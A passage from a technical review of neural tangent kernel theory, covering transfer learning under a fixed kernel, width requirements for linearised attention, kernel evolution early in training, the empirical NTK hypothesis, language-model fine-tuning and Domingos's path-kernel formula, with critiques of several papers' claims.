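The same reasoning limits transfer learning, in which a network trains on one task and then adapts to another, usually with less data. If the kernel is fixed, all that the first task leaves behind is a different starting function. Write Pg for the function that kernel regression reconstructs from the values of a target g at the training points. Starting from zero, training on the second task leaves the error g − Pg. Starting from a function f₁ learned on the first task, it leaves

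(g − f₁) − P(g − f₁)

The error is zero if f₁ equals g, and exactly twice what it would have been without pretraining if f₁ equals −g. Yet the two tasks need the same features, so a network with a good cat detector could switch between them by changing the sign of one output weight.

A commenter on the post objected that the argument covered only a single step of training, whereas fitting the data takes many. The poster answered that Jacot and colleagues had already proved the result for training of any fixed length. The commenter accepted the proof but doubted its interpretation. Researchers who study the inside of networks often find features in combinations of many units rather than in single ones, and small coordinated changes in many units can add up.

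The poster conceded that some combinations of units do change noticeably, such as the one that weights each unit by its effect on the output. But that combination is close to the output itself, and the poster expected almost all others not to change noticeably. The poster also withdrew the claim that a fixed kernel cannot transfer anything, and said instead that it transfers as little as possible. Knowledge about eyes would carry over only if eyes related to the output in the same way in both tasks.

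The commenter also cited an experiment by Maddox and colleagues that seemed to show transfer with the NTK. The poster read the paper and found that its kernel came from a network already trained on the first task, so the network had learned its features through ordinary training before the kernel was computed. Fixing the kernel after training is a different proposal from fixing it at the start.

A comparison of accuracies swayed the commenter more than the theory had. The poster cited a study that trained finite networks in the normal way and also solved the linear problem given by their empirical NTKs at the start of training. The kernel solution did worse by about 0.5 per cent on MNIST, 13 per cent on CIFAR and 18 per cent on part of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The loss in accuracy from keeping the kernel fixed therefore seems to grow with the difficulty of the task. Widening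 the networks narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

### Tests of the frozen-kernel account

The infinite-width theorems hold the depth fixed while the width grows, so they do not show how wide a deep network has to be. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, point out that the required width grows as the sixth power of the depth in one proof and exponentially in another. For ten layers, the sixth power is a million, before any constants. The proofs are known to work at these widths, but narrower networks may also come close to the infinite-width limit.

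Depth also affects how much the initial kernel depends on the random weights. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that when depth is large relative to width, the variance of the NTK far exceeds its mean, so different random starts give very different kernels. It also reports that practical networks normally have a small depth-to-width ratio. Many of them may therefore start with a fairly predictable kernel, but the kernel could still change during training.

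Wenger and colleagues tested this more directly by training networks on a sequence of tasks. Networks often lose accuracy on old tasks when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Some researchers had found that wide networks forget less and suspected that lazy training was the reason. Wenger and colleagues therefore also measured how far the parameters moved relative to the overall size of their initial values. In a lazy network, this ratio should approach zero as width grows, because the parameters move about the same distance while the overall size of their initial values increases.

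It did vanish in networks with one hidden layer trained on rotated handwritten digits, and these networks also forgot less as they widened. But ten-layer convolutional networks trained on photographs forgot less with width only if Wenger and colleagues stopped training early, when there was less to forget. When these networks were fully trained, their parameters still moved a long way, even at widths beyond those in practical use.

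Two further tests concerned algorithms that people had justified with NTK theory:

- **Fast optimisation.** A theorem guarantees rapid convergence for natural gradient descent, a more elaborate form of gradient descent, if the network's gradients change little within a certain distance of the start. Networks with one hidden layer failed this condition on just 16 data points, even with 10 million units. Wenger and colleagues checked it at random points at that distance, though, and training may follow a path along which the gradients change less.
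- **Decisions under uncertainty.** An algorithm used the NTK to estimate how unsure a network was about the reward of each action, and the theory prescribed how much weight to give this uncertainty. The prescribed weight grew so large that the algorithm explored almost at random and often did no better than random choice. Widening the network from 100 to 1,024 units made no visible difference, while a well-chosen constant weight worked best.

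The second failure reflects the looseness of the theoretical bounds more than any property of the kernel itself. Wenger and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the NTK and do not test the feature-learning limits.

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions instead. They generated 1,000 inputs with 15 coordinates and drew the target outputs from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. They then trained networks with 10,000 units per hidden layer on two thirds of the data and measured the error on the rest, averaged over 50 trials.

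| Method | Error, one hidden layer | Error, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Regression with the NTK that generated the data, or its two-layer version | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Regression with the kernel of an untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The networks' errors were about three times as large as the NTK's, whereas the two should have been close if the networks were equivalent to kernel regression. Adding a second layer reduced the networks' error by about 7 per cent but barely changed the kernel's. Liu, Tai and colleagues concluded that the equivalence does not hold well in practice.

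The experiment favours the kernel, because the answers were generated from it and no other method can beat it on average. That does not explain the gap by itself, since a network equivalent to the kernel would have the same advantage. But the theorem equates a trained network with kernel regression plus a term from the network's random initial output, and the comparison omits that term. Training may also have been incomplete, because errors along small eigenvalues take very long to disappear and the networks stopped after 3,000 or 6,000 passes through the data. The experiment still shows that a network with 10,000 units, trained with a small learning rate, can predict quite differently from its limiting kernel.

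The untrained network's kernel performed well, and Liu, Tai and colleagues saw this as a further problem because an untrained network has learned nothing. Their inference is weak because kernel regression uses the training data with any kernel, and two similar kernels can easily produce similar predictions.

### Linearised attention and the width of 10²⁴

Most of these tests used fully connected or convolutional networks. Today's language models are transformers, which rely on attention. An attention layer updates its representation of each word by taking a weighted average over other words in the text. It computes the weights from learned measures of similarity and passes them through a softmax, which makes them positive and add up to 1.

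*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) analyses a simplified form of attention with no softmax or learned weights. The training inputs are the rows of a matrix X, each scaled to length one. The attention step replaces X with XXᵀX, so each input becomes a sum of all training inputs, weighted by their similarity to it. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of m units then processes the result.

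The similarities between the original inputs form the matrix G = XXᵀ. After the attention step, the similarity matrix is

(XXᵀX)(XXᵀX)ᵀ = XXᵀXXᵀXXᵀ = G³

Cubing a symmetric matrix cubes its eigenvalues, so it also cubes the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest positive one. For two inputs with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues of G are 1.8 and 0.2, so κ is 9. After attention, the eigenvalues are 5.832 and 0.008, so κ is 729.

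To find the width, Minoza and colleagues compare the kernel of the finite network at the start of training, Kₘ, with its infinite-width limit K∞. They prove that the difference is at most about λ₁³√(n log n / m), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of G and n is the number of training inputs. They then ask for this bound to be smaller than a fraction ε of the smallest eigenvalue of K∞, which they take to be at least half the cube of the smallest positive eigenvalue of G. Solving for m gives

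m ≥ 4κ⁶ n log n / ε²

The condition number κ is raised to the sixth power because m appears under a square root, so solving for m squares κ³. For MNIST, κ is about 1,200 and n is 60,000, so κ⁶ n log n is about 2 × 10²⁴. For CIFAR-10, κ is about 8,700 and n is 50,000, which gives about 2 × 10²⁹. Layers in practical networks are at most about 10⁵ units wide.

Minoza and colleagues present these numbers as a minimum, but their proof does not establish one. An upper bound on the difference shows that a wide enough network has a small difference, but a narrower network might also have a small one. Their bound also assumes the worst case by comparing the largest possible error in any direction with the smallest eigenvalue, even though the error may lie mostly along directions with large eigenvalues, where it does little harm. In their appendix, they call the width a sufficient condition and acknowledge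 that a matching lower bound is still missing, so the paper's title overstates what they prove.

For these data sets, the argument does not even show that the width is sufficient. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so at most 784 eigenvalues of G can be positive, and the rest are zero. The inequality that the proof uses for the smallest eigenvalue of K∞ then shows only that this eigenvalue is at least zero. The proof replaces this zero with the smallest positive eigenvalue without justification. CIFAR-10 has the same problem, with 3,072 input values per image.

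The formula also fits poorly with the paper's experiments. For the plain ReLU network without attention, one remark gives a convergence width of order κ² n log n, which is about 10¹² for MNIST. Yet Minoza and colleagues treat it as evidence of convergence that the trained network's predictions get closer to those of the infinite-width kernel at widths up to 4,096.

| Data and network | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
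|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain ReLU | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST, with linearised attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, plain ReLU | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with linearised attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

The opposite trends are evidence that attention changes how the network relates to its kernel. But on CIFAR-10 the attention network was closer to its limit than the plain network at all three widths. When Minoza and colleagues compared the kernels themselves, ignoring their overall size, Kₘ moved gradually towards K∞ with width in both architectures. They attribute the remaining gap in predictions to the cubed eigenvalues, but cubing affects Kₘ and K∞ alike, so it can't by itself make them differ. They also trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, and with cross-entropy loss for ten classes, and the infinite-width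 theorems cover neither.

In another set of experiments, Minoza and colleagues used the empirical NTK of the trained network to estimate influence, the change in a test error when a training example is removed. They took the 10 per cent of training examples that helped most, changed each pixel value by at most 0.03 in a direction chosen to do damage, and computed the influence again. The flip rate is the share of these examples whose influence went from helpful to harmful.

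| Data | Plain ReLU | With linearised attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten classes | 3.3% | 28.9% | 8.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 15.0% | 31.2% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 3.1% | 19.1% | 6.2 |
| MNIST, two classes | 8.4% | 41.0% | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, cars and aeroplanes | 15.5% | 14.0% | 0.9 |

Minoza and colleagues' figure of two to nine times as many flips leaves out the last row, where attention made no real difference. They attribute this to a lower condition number for cars and aeroplanes. But the condition number does not predict the other ratios well, since CIFAR-10 has a higher condition number than MNIST but a smaller gap in flip rates. Plain ReLU networks can become just as unstable as attention networks. Training them on deliberately altered images raised their flip rate on MNIST from 3.3 to 43.4 per cent, slightly above the 42.2 per cent of attention networks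 trained the same way.

One likely cause of the higher flip rates is that this design computes every transformed input as a sum over the whole training set, so altering one training image alters the representations of all the others. In a transformer, attention normally connects only the words within one text, so other training texts don't enter the calculation. Transformers also learn the weights that determine similarity. Minoza and colleagues extend their formula to fixed weights of this kind, but acknowledge that the analysis no longer applies if those weights change along with the rest of the network. A transformer's parallel attention heads and the normalisation steps between its layers could also weaken the effect.

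The softmax makes an even larger difference. When Minoza and colleagues put it back, still without learned weights, the similarity scores were so close together that the softmax gave every training image nearly equal weight. Each input became roughly the average image, so all the inputs ended up pointing in nearly the same direction. Ziyin and colleagues found the same kind of averaging in attention heads with learned weights, as long as those weights are near zero. The weights that decide which words attend to which first appear in their expansion at the fourth order. Training therefore has to create the attention pattern in a transformer that starts with small weights, and a linear approximation around the start would largely miss it.

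## What changes early in training and what settles

The claim that a network is "linear early in training" can mean that it first learns an almost linear function of its raw input and only later makes much use of its nonlinear units. It can also mean that the network's kernel changes rapidly but briefly and then settles, so that for the rest of training the network behaves like a linear model in features it has already learned. Experiments support both claims to some degree, but only the claim about learned features is relevant to the second step of the argument.

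### A linear function of the input

In 2020, Hu, Xiao and colleagues, in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, proved that a network with one hidden layer can start out almost linear in its input. If one trains the network and a certain linear model by gradient descent with the same learning rate ε, the two make nearly the same predictions for the first

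T = c · d log d / ε

steps, where d is the number of input coordinates and c is a constant. The average squared gap between their predictions shrinks as a power of 1/d.

The result depends on the fact that random inputs with many coordinates are almost at right angles to each other. If two inputs of length one meet at an angle α close to a right angle, the infinite-width ReLU kernel is approximately

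K ≈ 0.16 + 0.5 cos α + 0.24 cos² α

With 400 coordinates, the cosine is typically about 0.05 in size, so the squared term contributes 0.0006, compared with 0.025 from the linear term. Without the squared term, the kernel is a constant plus half the inner product of the inputs, so a kernel machine using it can only compute a linear function of the input plus a constant. The approximation is poor for the similarity of an input to itself, giving 0.66 instead of 1. This error hardly matters if there are many more examples than coordinates, because the similarities between different examples then dominate the kernel matrix.

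The theorem therefore requires enough examples but not an enormous network. Up to constants, the number of examples and the width must both exceed d^(1+δ) for some fixed δ between 0 and ¼. For inputs with 1,000 coordinates and δ = 0.1, that is about 2,000. The network can have fewer hidden units than there are training examples, and it can leave the lazy regime later in training. The labels only have to be bounded, but the inputs must be a linear transformation of independent random numbers without heavy tails, and no direction may carry a large share of the variance.

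This version of the theorem covers training only the hidden weights. If the output weights also train, the linear model needs the input's length as an extra feature. Hu and colleagues tested this with a target that depended on the input's length, and the linear model with the extra feature followed a ReLU network much more closely than the one without it.

If the data varies appreciably in every direction, T steps bring the linear model close to its best fit. The network therefore learns roughly the best linear function before anything more complicated. Hu and colleagues trained a network of 256 units on 20,000 artificial examples with 50 coordinates each. For the first 1,000 steps, the network's losses were indistinguishable from the linear model's, and the two models' outputs on five test examples agreed closely. After that, the linear model stopped improving while the network kept learning.

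They found the same pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks with four hidden layers, trained to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. For about 1,000 steps, both networks reduced only the error that a linear function of the input can remove, at the same pace as the linear model. They then began to reduce the remaining error. This match is an experimental finding, because the theorem does not cover photographs, in which a few directions carry most of the variance. The match ends when the network begins to learn what a linear model cannot, so it can't justify explaining a trained network by a linear function of the pixels.

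### A kernel that changes quickly, then slowly

Much of the evidence for a kernel that settles comes from *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020). Its experiments computed the empirical NTK of convolutional networks at many moments of training and compared the resulting matrices. The distance between two kernel matrices K and K′ was

1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

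where the inner product and the norms treat each matrix as one long list of numbers. Multiplying a kernel by a constant does not count as a change. If two images begin with a similarity of 0 and end with a similarity of 0.5, while each keeps a similarity of 1 to itself, the distance is 0.11. The kernel's velocity is the distance it covers in 0.4 epochs, divided by that time. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

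The main experiments used ResNet20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The kernel's velocity fell steeply over the first few epochs and then stayed low. The on or off states of the ReLU units followed a similar course. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which alone would slow the kernel, but the same pattern appeared at a constant learning rate.

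The first few epochs also determined which solution the network would end up near. Fort and colleagues made two copies of a network at different points in training, then finished training them on the same data in different random orders. They then mixed the parameters of the two trained networks in various proportions. The mixtures made many more errors than either network when the copies were made at the start of training, but this difference almost disappeared when they were made after two or three epochs.

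They used checkpoint linearisation to find out when the kernel becomes useful. They trained a network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linearisation around the parameters at that point, and trained this linear model for up to 200 more epochs. Switching to the linear model after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of the error from linearising at the start. Switching between epochs 30 and 90, which is 15 to 45 per cent of the way through training, gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training, so the features were by then good enough for a linear model to complete the training.

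With a very small learning rate, continuing ordinary training worked better than switching to the linearised model only if the switch came within the first few epochs. At normal learning rates, ordinary training kept an advantage unless the switch was delayed until epoch 30 to 90.

These results do not show that the feature space becomes fixed. The kernel's rate of change levelled off above zero, so the kernel kept changing until the end of training. In some networks it also changes much later, when they suddenly begin to generalise. The comparison also favoured the linear model, because Fort and colleagues stopped that model's training where its test error was lowest. Even two models with the same error rate may misclassify different images.

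In their experiment with WideResNet, a network with wider layers, the linearised model again became accurate when they switched to training it late enough. But putting its final parameters back into the original network did not improve the network's accuracy, because training had moved the linearised model to parameters where it no longer approximated the network.

### Kernels that align before the loss falls

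A kernel can change a lot during training and still describe the trained network, if it changes before the network starts to fit the data. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found this in some networks with small initial weights and called it silent alignment.

At first, the kernel and the network's output are both tiny. The kernel aligns with the task while the loss barely changes. Then the kernel grows and the loss falls, but the ratios between kernel values stay the same. This growth affects the speed of training but not its result, because the formula k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y gives the same answer if every kernel value doubles. The trained network is therefore close to kernel regression with its final kernel. If the initial weights have size σ and the network has L layers, the difference between the two is of order σ^L.

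Atanasov and colleagues measured a kernel's alignment with the labels y by

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

With labels of 1 and −1, the alignment is 1 if the kernel registers only whether two examples have the same label.

The linear network f(x) = aᵀWx, with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function, is simple enough to analyse. Its NTK is

K(x, x′) = ⟨Wx, Wx′⟩ + ‖a‖²⟨x, x′⟩

Suppose that the right answer is s times the component of x along some direction β, and that the data are whitened, meaning that every direction has the same variance. After a time of about 1/s, W has turned towards β, and the kernel is proportional to

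⟨x, x′⟩ + ⟨β, x⟩⟨β, x′⟩

Similarity along β now counts twice as much as similarity in any other direction, or L times as much in a linear network with L layers. The loss doesn't begin to fall until about time (1/s) log(s/σ²). For s = 1, this is 4.6 if σ = 0.1 and 9.2 if σ = 0.01, so smaller initial weights give the kernel more time to align before the loss falls.

The effect also appeared in networks with nonlinear units. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. The alignment stopped changing at about time 50, but the loss and the size of the kernel only began to change at about time 300. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's predictions on test images, but regression with the initial kernel did not. In a convolutional network trained with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images, the network's predictions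 correlated strongly with those of its final kernel.

Without whitening, the kernel first turns in the wrong direction. If one input coordinate has a variance of 4 and another a variance of 1, and both matter equally for the answer, the early gradient is larger for the coordinate with the larger variance. The first layer therefore turns towards (4, 1) instead of (1, 1), which is 31 degrees off. It has to correct this while the loss is falling, so the kernel changes in more than scale during that time. In experiments with unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, the ReLU network's predictions differed from those of its final kernel, although the final kernel still described the network much better than the initial one did. Silent alignment shows that a network can learn features and still end up as a kernel machine, but unprocessed images do not meet its conditions.

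### The empirical NTK hypothesis

The empirical NTK hypothesis extends this idea to networks in general. According to the hypothesis, kernel regression with the kernel from the end of training reproduces the trained network. Write K_T and k_T(x) for the matrix K and the list k(x) computed with the final kernel. The regression predicts

f̂(x) = k_T(x)ᵀ(K_T + λI)⁻¹y

where λ, the ridge penalty, is a small number that limits how closely the regression fits noise in the labels. Checkpoint linearisation starts from the network's output at the checkpoint and adds to it. This formula discards the output and keeps only the kernel.

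"Reproduces" may mean that the regression is about as accurate as the network, or that it makes the same predictions. Explaining individual predictions requires the latter.

Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta tested the hypothesis on a network that uses a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting (*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, 2026). *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, by Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), covers 121 data sets from the UCI collection, a common benchmark for classifiers. Earlier, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard gave an 18-layer network an artificial two-class task (*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, 2021).

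| Task and measure | Trained network | Its final kernel | An untrained kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors, mean error | 2.11 K | 2.24 K | 21.7 K |
| 121 UCI data sets, mean accuracy | 79.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| Artificial task, accuracy | 64.7% | 57.8% | 92.8% |

The superconductor result fits the hypothesis well, at least in terms of accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues conclude from the initial kernel's large error that the useful structure emerged during training. But the average temperature was about 17.5 K, so always predicting zero would have given a smaller error. A poor choice of λ or some other technical problem may have contributed to the initial kernel's error, so the tenfold difference probably exaggerates what the network learned.

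On the UCI data, the final kernel was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than the network, so the two must have disagreed on at least 5.8 per cent of cases. Schwab and colleagues infer that the network's output is redundant once one has its kernel. However, they report the kernel's best test accuracy over a range of settings, which biases the comparison in its favour. The network was also a weak baseline, since even random forests, an older method based on decision trees, reached 82.0 per cent.

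Schwab and colleagues also prove that once the kernel has stopped changing, further training adds a kernel machine to the network's existing output. This does not imply the hypothesis, because the formula still includes that existing output, and only experiments support leaving it out. To support the assumption that the kernel stops changing, they cite Fort and colleagues, who found that it kept changing.

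For the artificial task, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues labelled CIFAR-10 photographs by the sign of the 400th eigenfunction of the network's initial NTK. The initial kernel suits this task by construction and reached 92.8 per cent accuracy. Training changed the kernel into one that did much worse on new images, and the network also did badly. The final kernel reproduced the network's failure only roughly, since its margin over the 50 per cent expected from guessing was about half the network's.

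Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the kernel changes mostly in one direction. They trained a small convolutional network on the 500th eigenfunction and measured how well the kernel aligned with each of the first 1,000 eigenfunctions before and after training. Alignment with the 500th grew far more than alignment with any other, and the other alignments stayed in roughly the same proportions to each other. This change lets a network fit its training labels much faster than its initial kernel can. Its effect on accuracy for new images depends on the task. On a more natural task, sorting CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes, the change greatly improved the accuracy of some networks.

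The size of the kernel limits larger tests. For a network with ten outputs, the kernel matrix of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has 500,000 rows and columns and takes more than 1.8 terabytes. In *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022) replace the ten outputs with their rescaled sum, which makes the matrix 100 times smaller. They prove that, for a network with random initial weights, this approximation approaches the full kernel as the network becomes wider.

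The proof does not cover trained networks, so the paper tests them on 1,000 training images and 500 test images. As training went on, regressions with the small and full kernels gave increasingly similar predictions, and the small kernel was almost always more accurate. An approximate kernel can therefore be more accurate than the kernel it approximates, which complicates using an approximation to test the hypothesis. The tests compare only the two kernels, so they do not show whether either one reproduces the network.

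### What a kernel computed after training already contains

Even a perfect fit would not explain how the network learned, because the final kernel depends on the final parameters, which training has already adapted to the labels.

Take a two-layer linear network with two input coordinates. It has learned from many examples that the right answer is x₁ and that x₂ is irrelevant. By the formula for whitened data, its final kernel is proportional to 2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. Now discard the network and use this kernel for a new regression with a single training example, the input (1, 1) with the answer 1. The regression gives

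f̂(x) = (2x₁ + x₂) / 3

The regression gives x₁ twice the weight of x₂, although nothing in the example favours x₁. The extra weight comes from the earlier examples, through the kernel. The untrained kernel x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ would give (x₁ + x₂)/2. The final kernel of a ten-layer network would give (10x₁ + x₂)/11, which is close to the correct rule.

In many networks, the gradient features even contain the network itself. If a ReLU network has L layers of weights and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^L. By a theorem of Euler's, any function that scales in this way satisfies

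f(x; θ) = (1/L) ⟨θ, ∇f(x; θ)⟩

The network is therefore exactly a linear model in its gradient features, with weights θ/L. For example, the model abx equals half of a · bx + b · ax.

*Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) considers the gap between a network and the best linear model in its gradient features at fixed parameters. In a ReLU network without biases, this gap is zero at every moment, even before training, so a small gap is not evidence that training has settled. Kernel regression is a harder test because it has to find the weights from the training labels. If it reproduces the network's predictions, it explains how to get them from the final features, but not how the network learned those features. A regression with the final kernel also leaves out any change in the features that removing a training example would have caused.

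### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a model already trained on a large body of data and trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. The kernel at the start of fine-tuning already contains the features learned in pretraining, so it can stay fixed and still be useful, unlike the kernel of a network with random weights.

Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that, on several image recognition tasks, kernel regression with a pretrained network's NTK came within six percentage points of fine-tuning's accuracy. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Malladi, Wettig and colleagues investigated whether the kernel also describes the fine-tuning of language models. They define fine-tuning as showing kernel behaviour if a linear approximation predicts how each step changes the output, and if the gradients stay close to their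 values before fine-tuning.

"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" compares two ways of adapting a model to a task such as judging whether a review is positive. In standard fine-tuning, a new output layer on top of the model predicts the class. In prompt-based fine-tuning, the developer adds a phrase with a blank to the review, such as "It was ___", and the model fills in "great" or "terrible". On 14 language tasks, regression with the pretrained model's neural tangent kernel (NTK) performed well only in the prompt-based version, and only with a meaningful prompt. When the regression performed well, a fixed kernel could often describe the course of fine-tuning too.

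Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the prompted task and pretraining, where the models also learned to fill in missing words. If a model can almost solve the task from the start, its errors are small and its parameters hardly need to change. Their proof takes the width to infinity and assumes that an infinitely wide pretrained model would solve the prompted task perfectly. A new output layer with random weights violates this assumption because its first answers are arbitrary. In their experiments, however, they trained the new layer before fine-tuning the rest of the model, so arbitrary first answers may not fully explain why the kernel failed in standard fine-tuning.

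The choice of optimiser also changes the kernel. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, whereas the NTK describes plain gradient descent. Early in training, Adam moves every parameter by roughly the same amount, however steep its slope. Malladi and colleagues therefore kept only the signs of the gradient at the training input:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), sign ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained parameters. Swapping x and x′ can change the result, so this is not a kernel in the usual sense, and they also used a symmetric version with signs on both sides. Neither covers the whole of training. According to Malladi and colleagues, Littwin and Yang found that no kernel can describe the later stages of training with Adam when each step uses a large batch of examples.

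These results come from models that fill in blanks, fine-tuned on small data sets, sometimes with only a few dozen examples. Linearity is less likely to hold for longer fine-tuning on more data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that networks trained from random weights gained most of their advantage over linearised ones on larger training sets, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also expect linearisation around a trained network to work best for new tasks that resemble the old one, because training has already adapted the kernel to that kind of task.

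## Why an exact kernel formula is not yet an explanation

The kernel of an ordinary network changes during training, so a single kernel from the start or the end describes the network only approximately. But the equation for how fast the outputs change is exact at every moment if it uses the kernel at that moment. Domingos added up the changes in the outputs over all of training and obtained a formula that holds for any differentiable model trained by gradient flow, whatever its width.

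### Adding up the kernel along the training path

Write K_t for the NTK at time t and eᵢ(t) for the error on training example i at that time. With squared loss, integrating the output's speed, −Σᵢ eᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ), from the start of training to its end at time T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ eᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

The trained network's output at x is its initial output at x plus one term for each training example. An example contributes a lot if the network still made a large error on it while the kernel between it and x was large. For losses other than squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to the output replaces the error.

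A model with two parameters and three input coordinates is small enough to check this by hand:

f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂ + abx₃

Let a and b start at 1, and let the training inputs be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with the right answer 2. The outputs on these inputs are a and b, so training raises each parameter from 1 to 2, following the curve 2 − exp(−t). At the new input (0, 0, 1) the output is ab, which rises from 1 to 4. The kernel between this input and the first training input equals b, and the error on the first example is −exp(−t). The first example therefore contributes

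∫ exp(−t) (2 − exp(−t)) dt = 2 − ½ = 1.5

if training continues indefinitely. The second contributes the same amount, and 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.

To bring the formula into the form of a kernel machine, Domingos defined the path kernel, which is the NTK integrated over training:

P(x, x′) = ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, x′) dt

He then multiplied and divided each term of the sum by P(x, xᵢ), which gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) P(x, xᵢ)

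The weight aᵢ(x) is the average of −eᵢ(t) over training, with each moment weighted by K_t(x, xᵢ). Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, which memorise their training data and predict by similarity. He also concluded that deep networks do not discover new representations in the way people usually suppose. But the gradients in what he calls a superposition of the training examples change during training, whereas the two feature lists that added up to (3, −1) in the small linear model stayed fixed.

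### Weights that change with the input

Unlike the weights of an ordinary kernel machine, the weight aᵢ(x) in Domingos's formula depends on the new input x. For the two-parameter model trained until T = 10, the first training example has these values:

| New input | Contribution to the output | Path kernel | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 19 | 0.079 |
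| (−1.9, 0, 1) | −0.4 | 0.000045 | −8,800 |

For the last input, the kernel is negative early in training and positive later, so its integral, the path kernel, is almost zero. The contribution is not, because the error is larger early on. For a slightly different input the path kernel is exactly zero, and then no weight can produce the contribution. With longer training, the path kernels in the first two rows have roughly doubled by T = 20 and the weights have roughly halved, although the model has hardly changed. The contributions are well defined in all these cases, but dividing them into a weight and a similarity tells us little.

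In his talk slides, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, Domingos answers that the coefficients depend on x "but only through kernels". This is correct, but they depend on the kernel's values at every moment of training, and the path kernel keeps only the total. He also offers a version in which the errors move into the kernel and every weight becomes −1. The resulting function is not symmetric, as a kernel must be, because it uses the error on the training input but not on the new one. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to a similar construction by Chen and colleagues in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*.

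Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, also found the changing weights hard to interpret and preferred the formula as it stood before the division. In their view, the exact kernel machine is the network's rate of change at each moment. The trained network is the sum of a continuous series of kernel machines, each with its own kernel and weights, plus an initial output that also depends on x.

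The formula also assumes infinitely small steps on the full data set. Courtois and colleagues proved that with finite steps the error is at most of the order of the sum of the squared learning rates. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) calculates the leading part of this error, which is another sum over training examples, with a similarity that gives more weight to directions in which the loss has high curvature. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to random batches, momentum and Adam. The extended formula describes the network's output averaged over the random choice of batches, up to an error proportional to the learning rate. Both papers assume smooth networks, which excludes ReLU units.

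### An exact kernel machine for finite classifiers

Bell and colleagues removed the approximation by following the steps that training actually took. Suppose the two-parameter model trains in a single step with learning rate 1, which moves a and b from 1 to 2 at once. At the start of the step, the output ab has a slope of 1 in each parameter, so the starting gradient predicts a rise of 2. The actual rise is 3. Bell and colleagues instead average the new input's gradient along the straight line between the old and new parameters. Both slopes then average 1.5, and the predicted rise is 3. In general, for a step from θₛ to θₛ₊₁,

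f(x; θₛ₊₁) − f(x; θₛ) = −ε Σᵢ eᵢ ⟨∫₀¹ ∇f(x; θₛ(u)) du, ∇f(xᵢ; θₛ)⟩

where θₛ(u) runs along the line as u goes from 0 to 1. The gradients of the training examples stay at their values from the start of the step, because those values determined where the step went.

Adding up the steps gives an exact sum of kernel machines, one per step. Merging them into a single kernel machine with fixed weights takes three further conditions:

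- **A constant start.** The untrained network must give the same output for every input. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting the weights of the last layer to zero.
- **A constant slope of the loss.** The slope of the loss with respect to the output must be the same at every step. Cross-entropy meets this condition if one counts the log-softmax, which turns scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The loss is then minus the output for the right class, so its slope is always −1 for that class and 0 for the others. Squared error does not meet the condition, because its slope is proportional to the error.
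- **Two kinds of input.** The feature map has to register whether an input is a training example or a new input, since it takes the gradient of the first at the start of each step and of the second along the line. An image from the training set therefore has different features when someone presents it as a new input, and the kernel need not be continuous.

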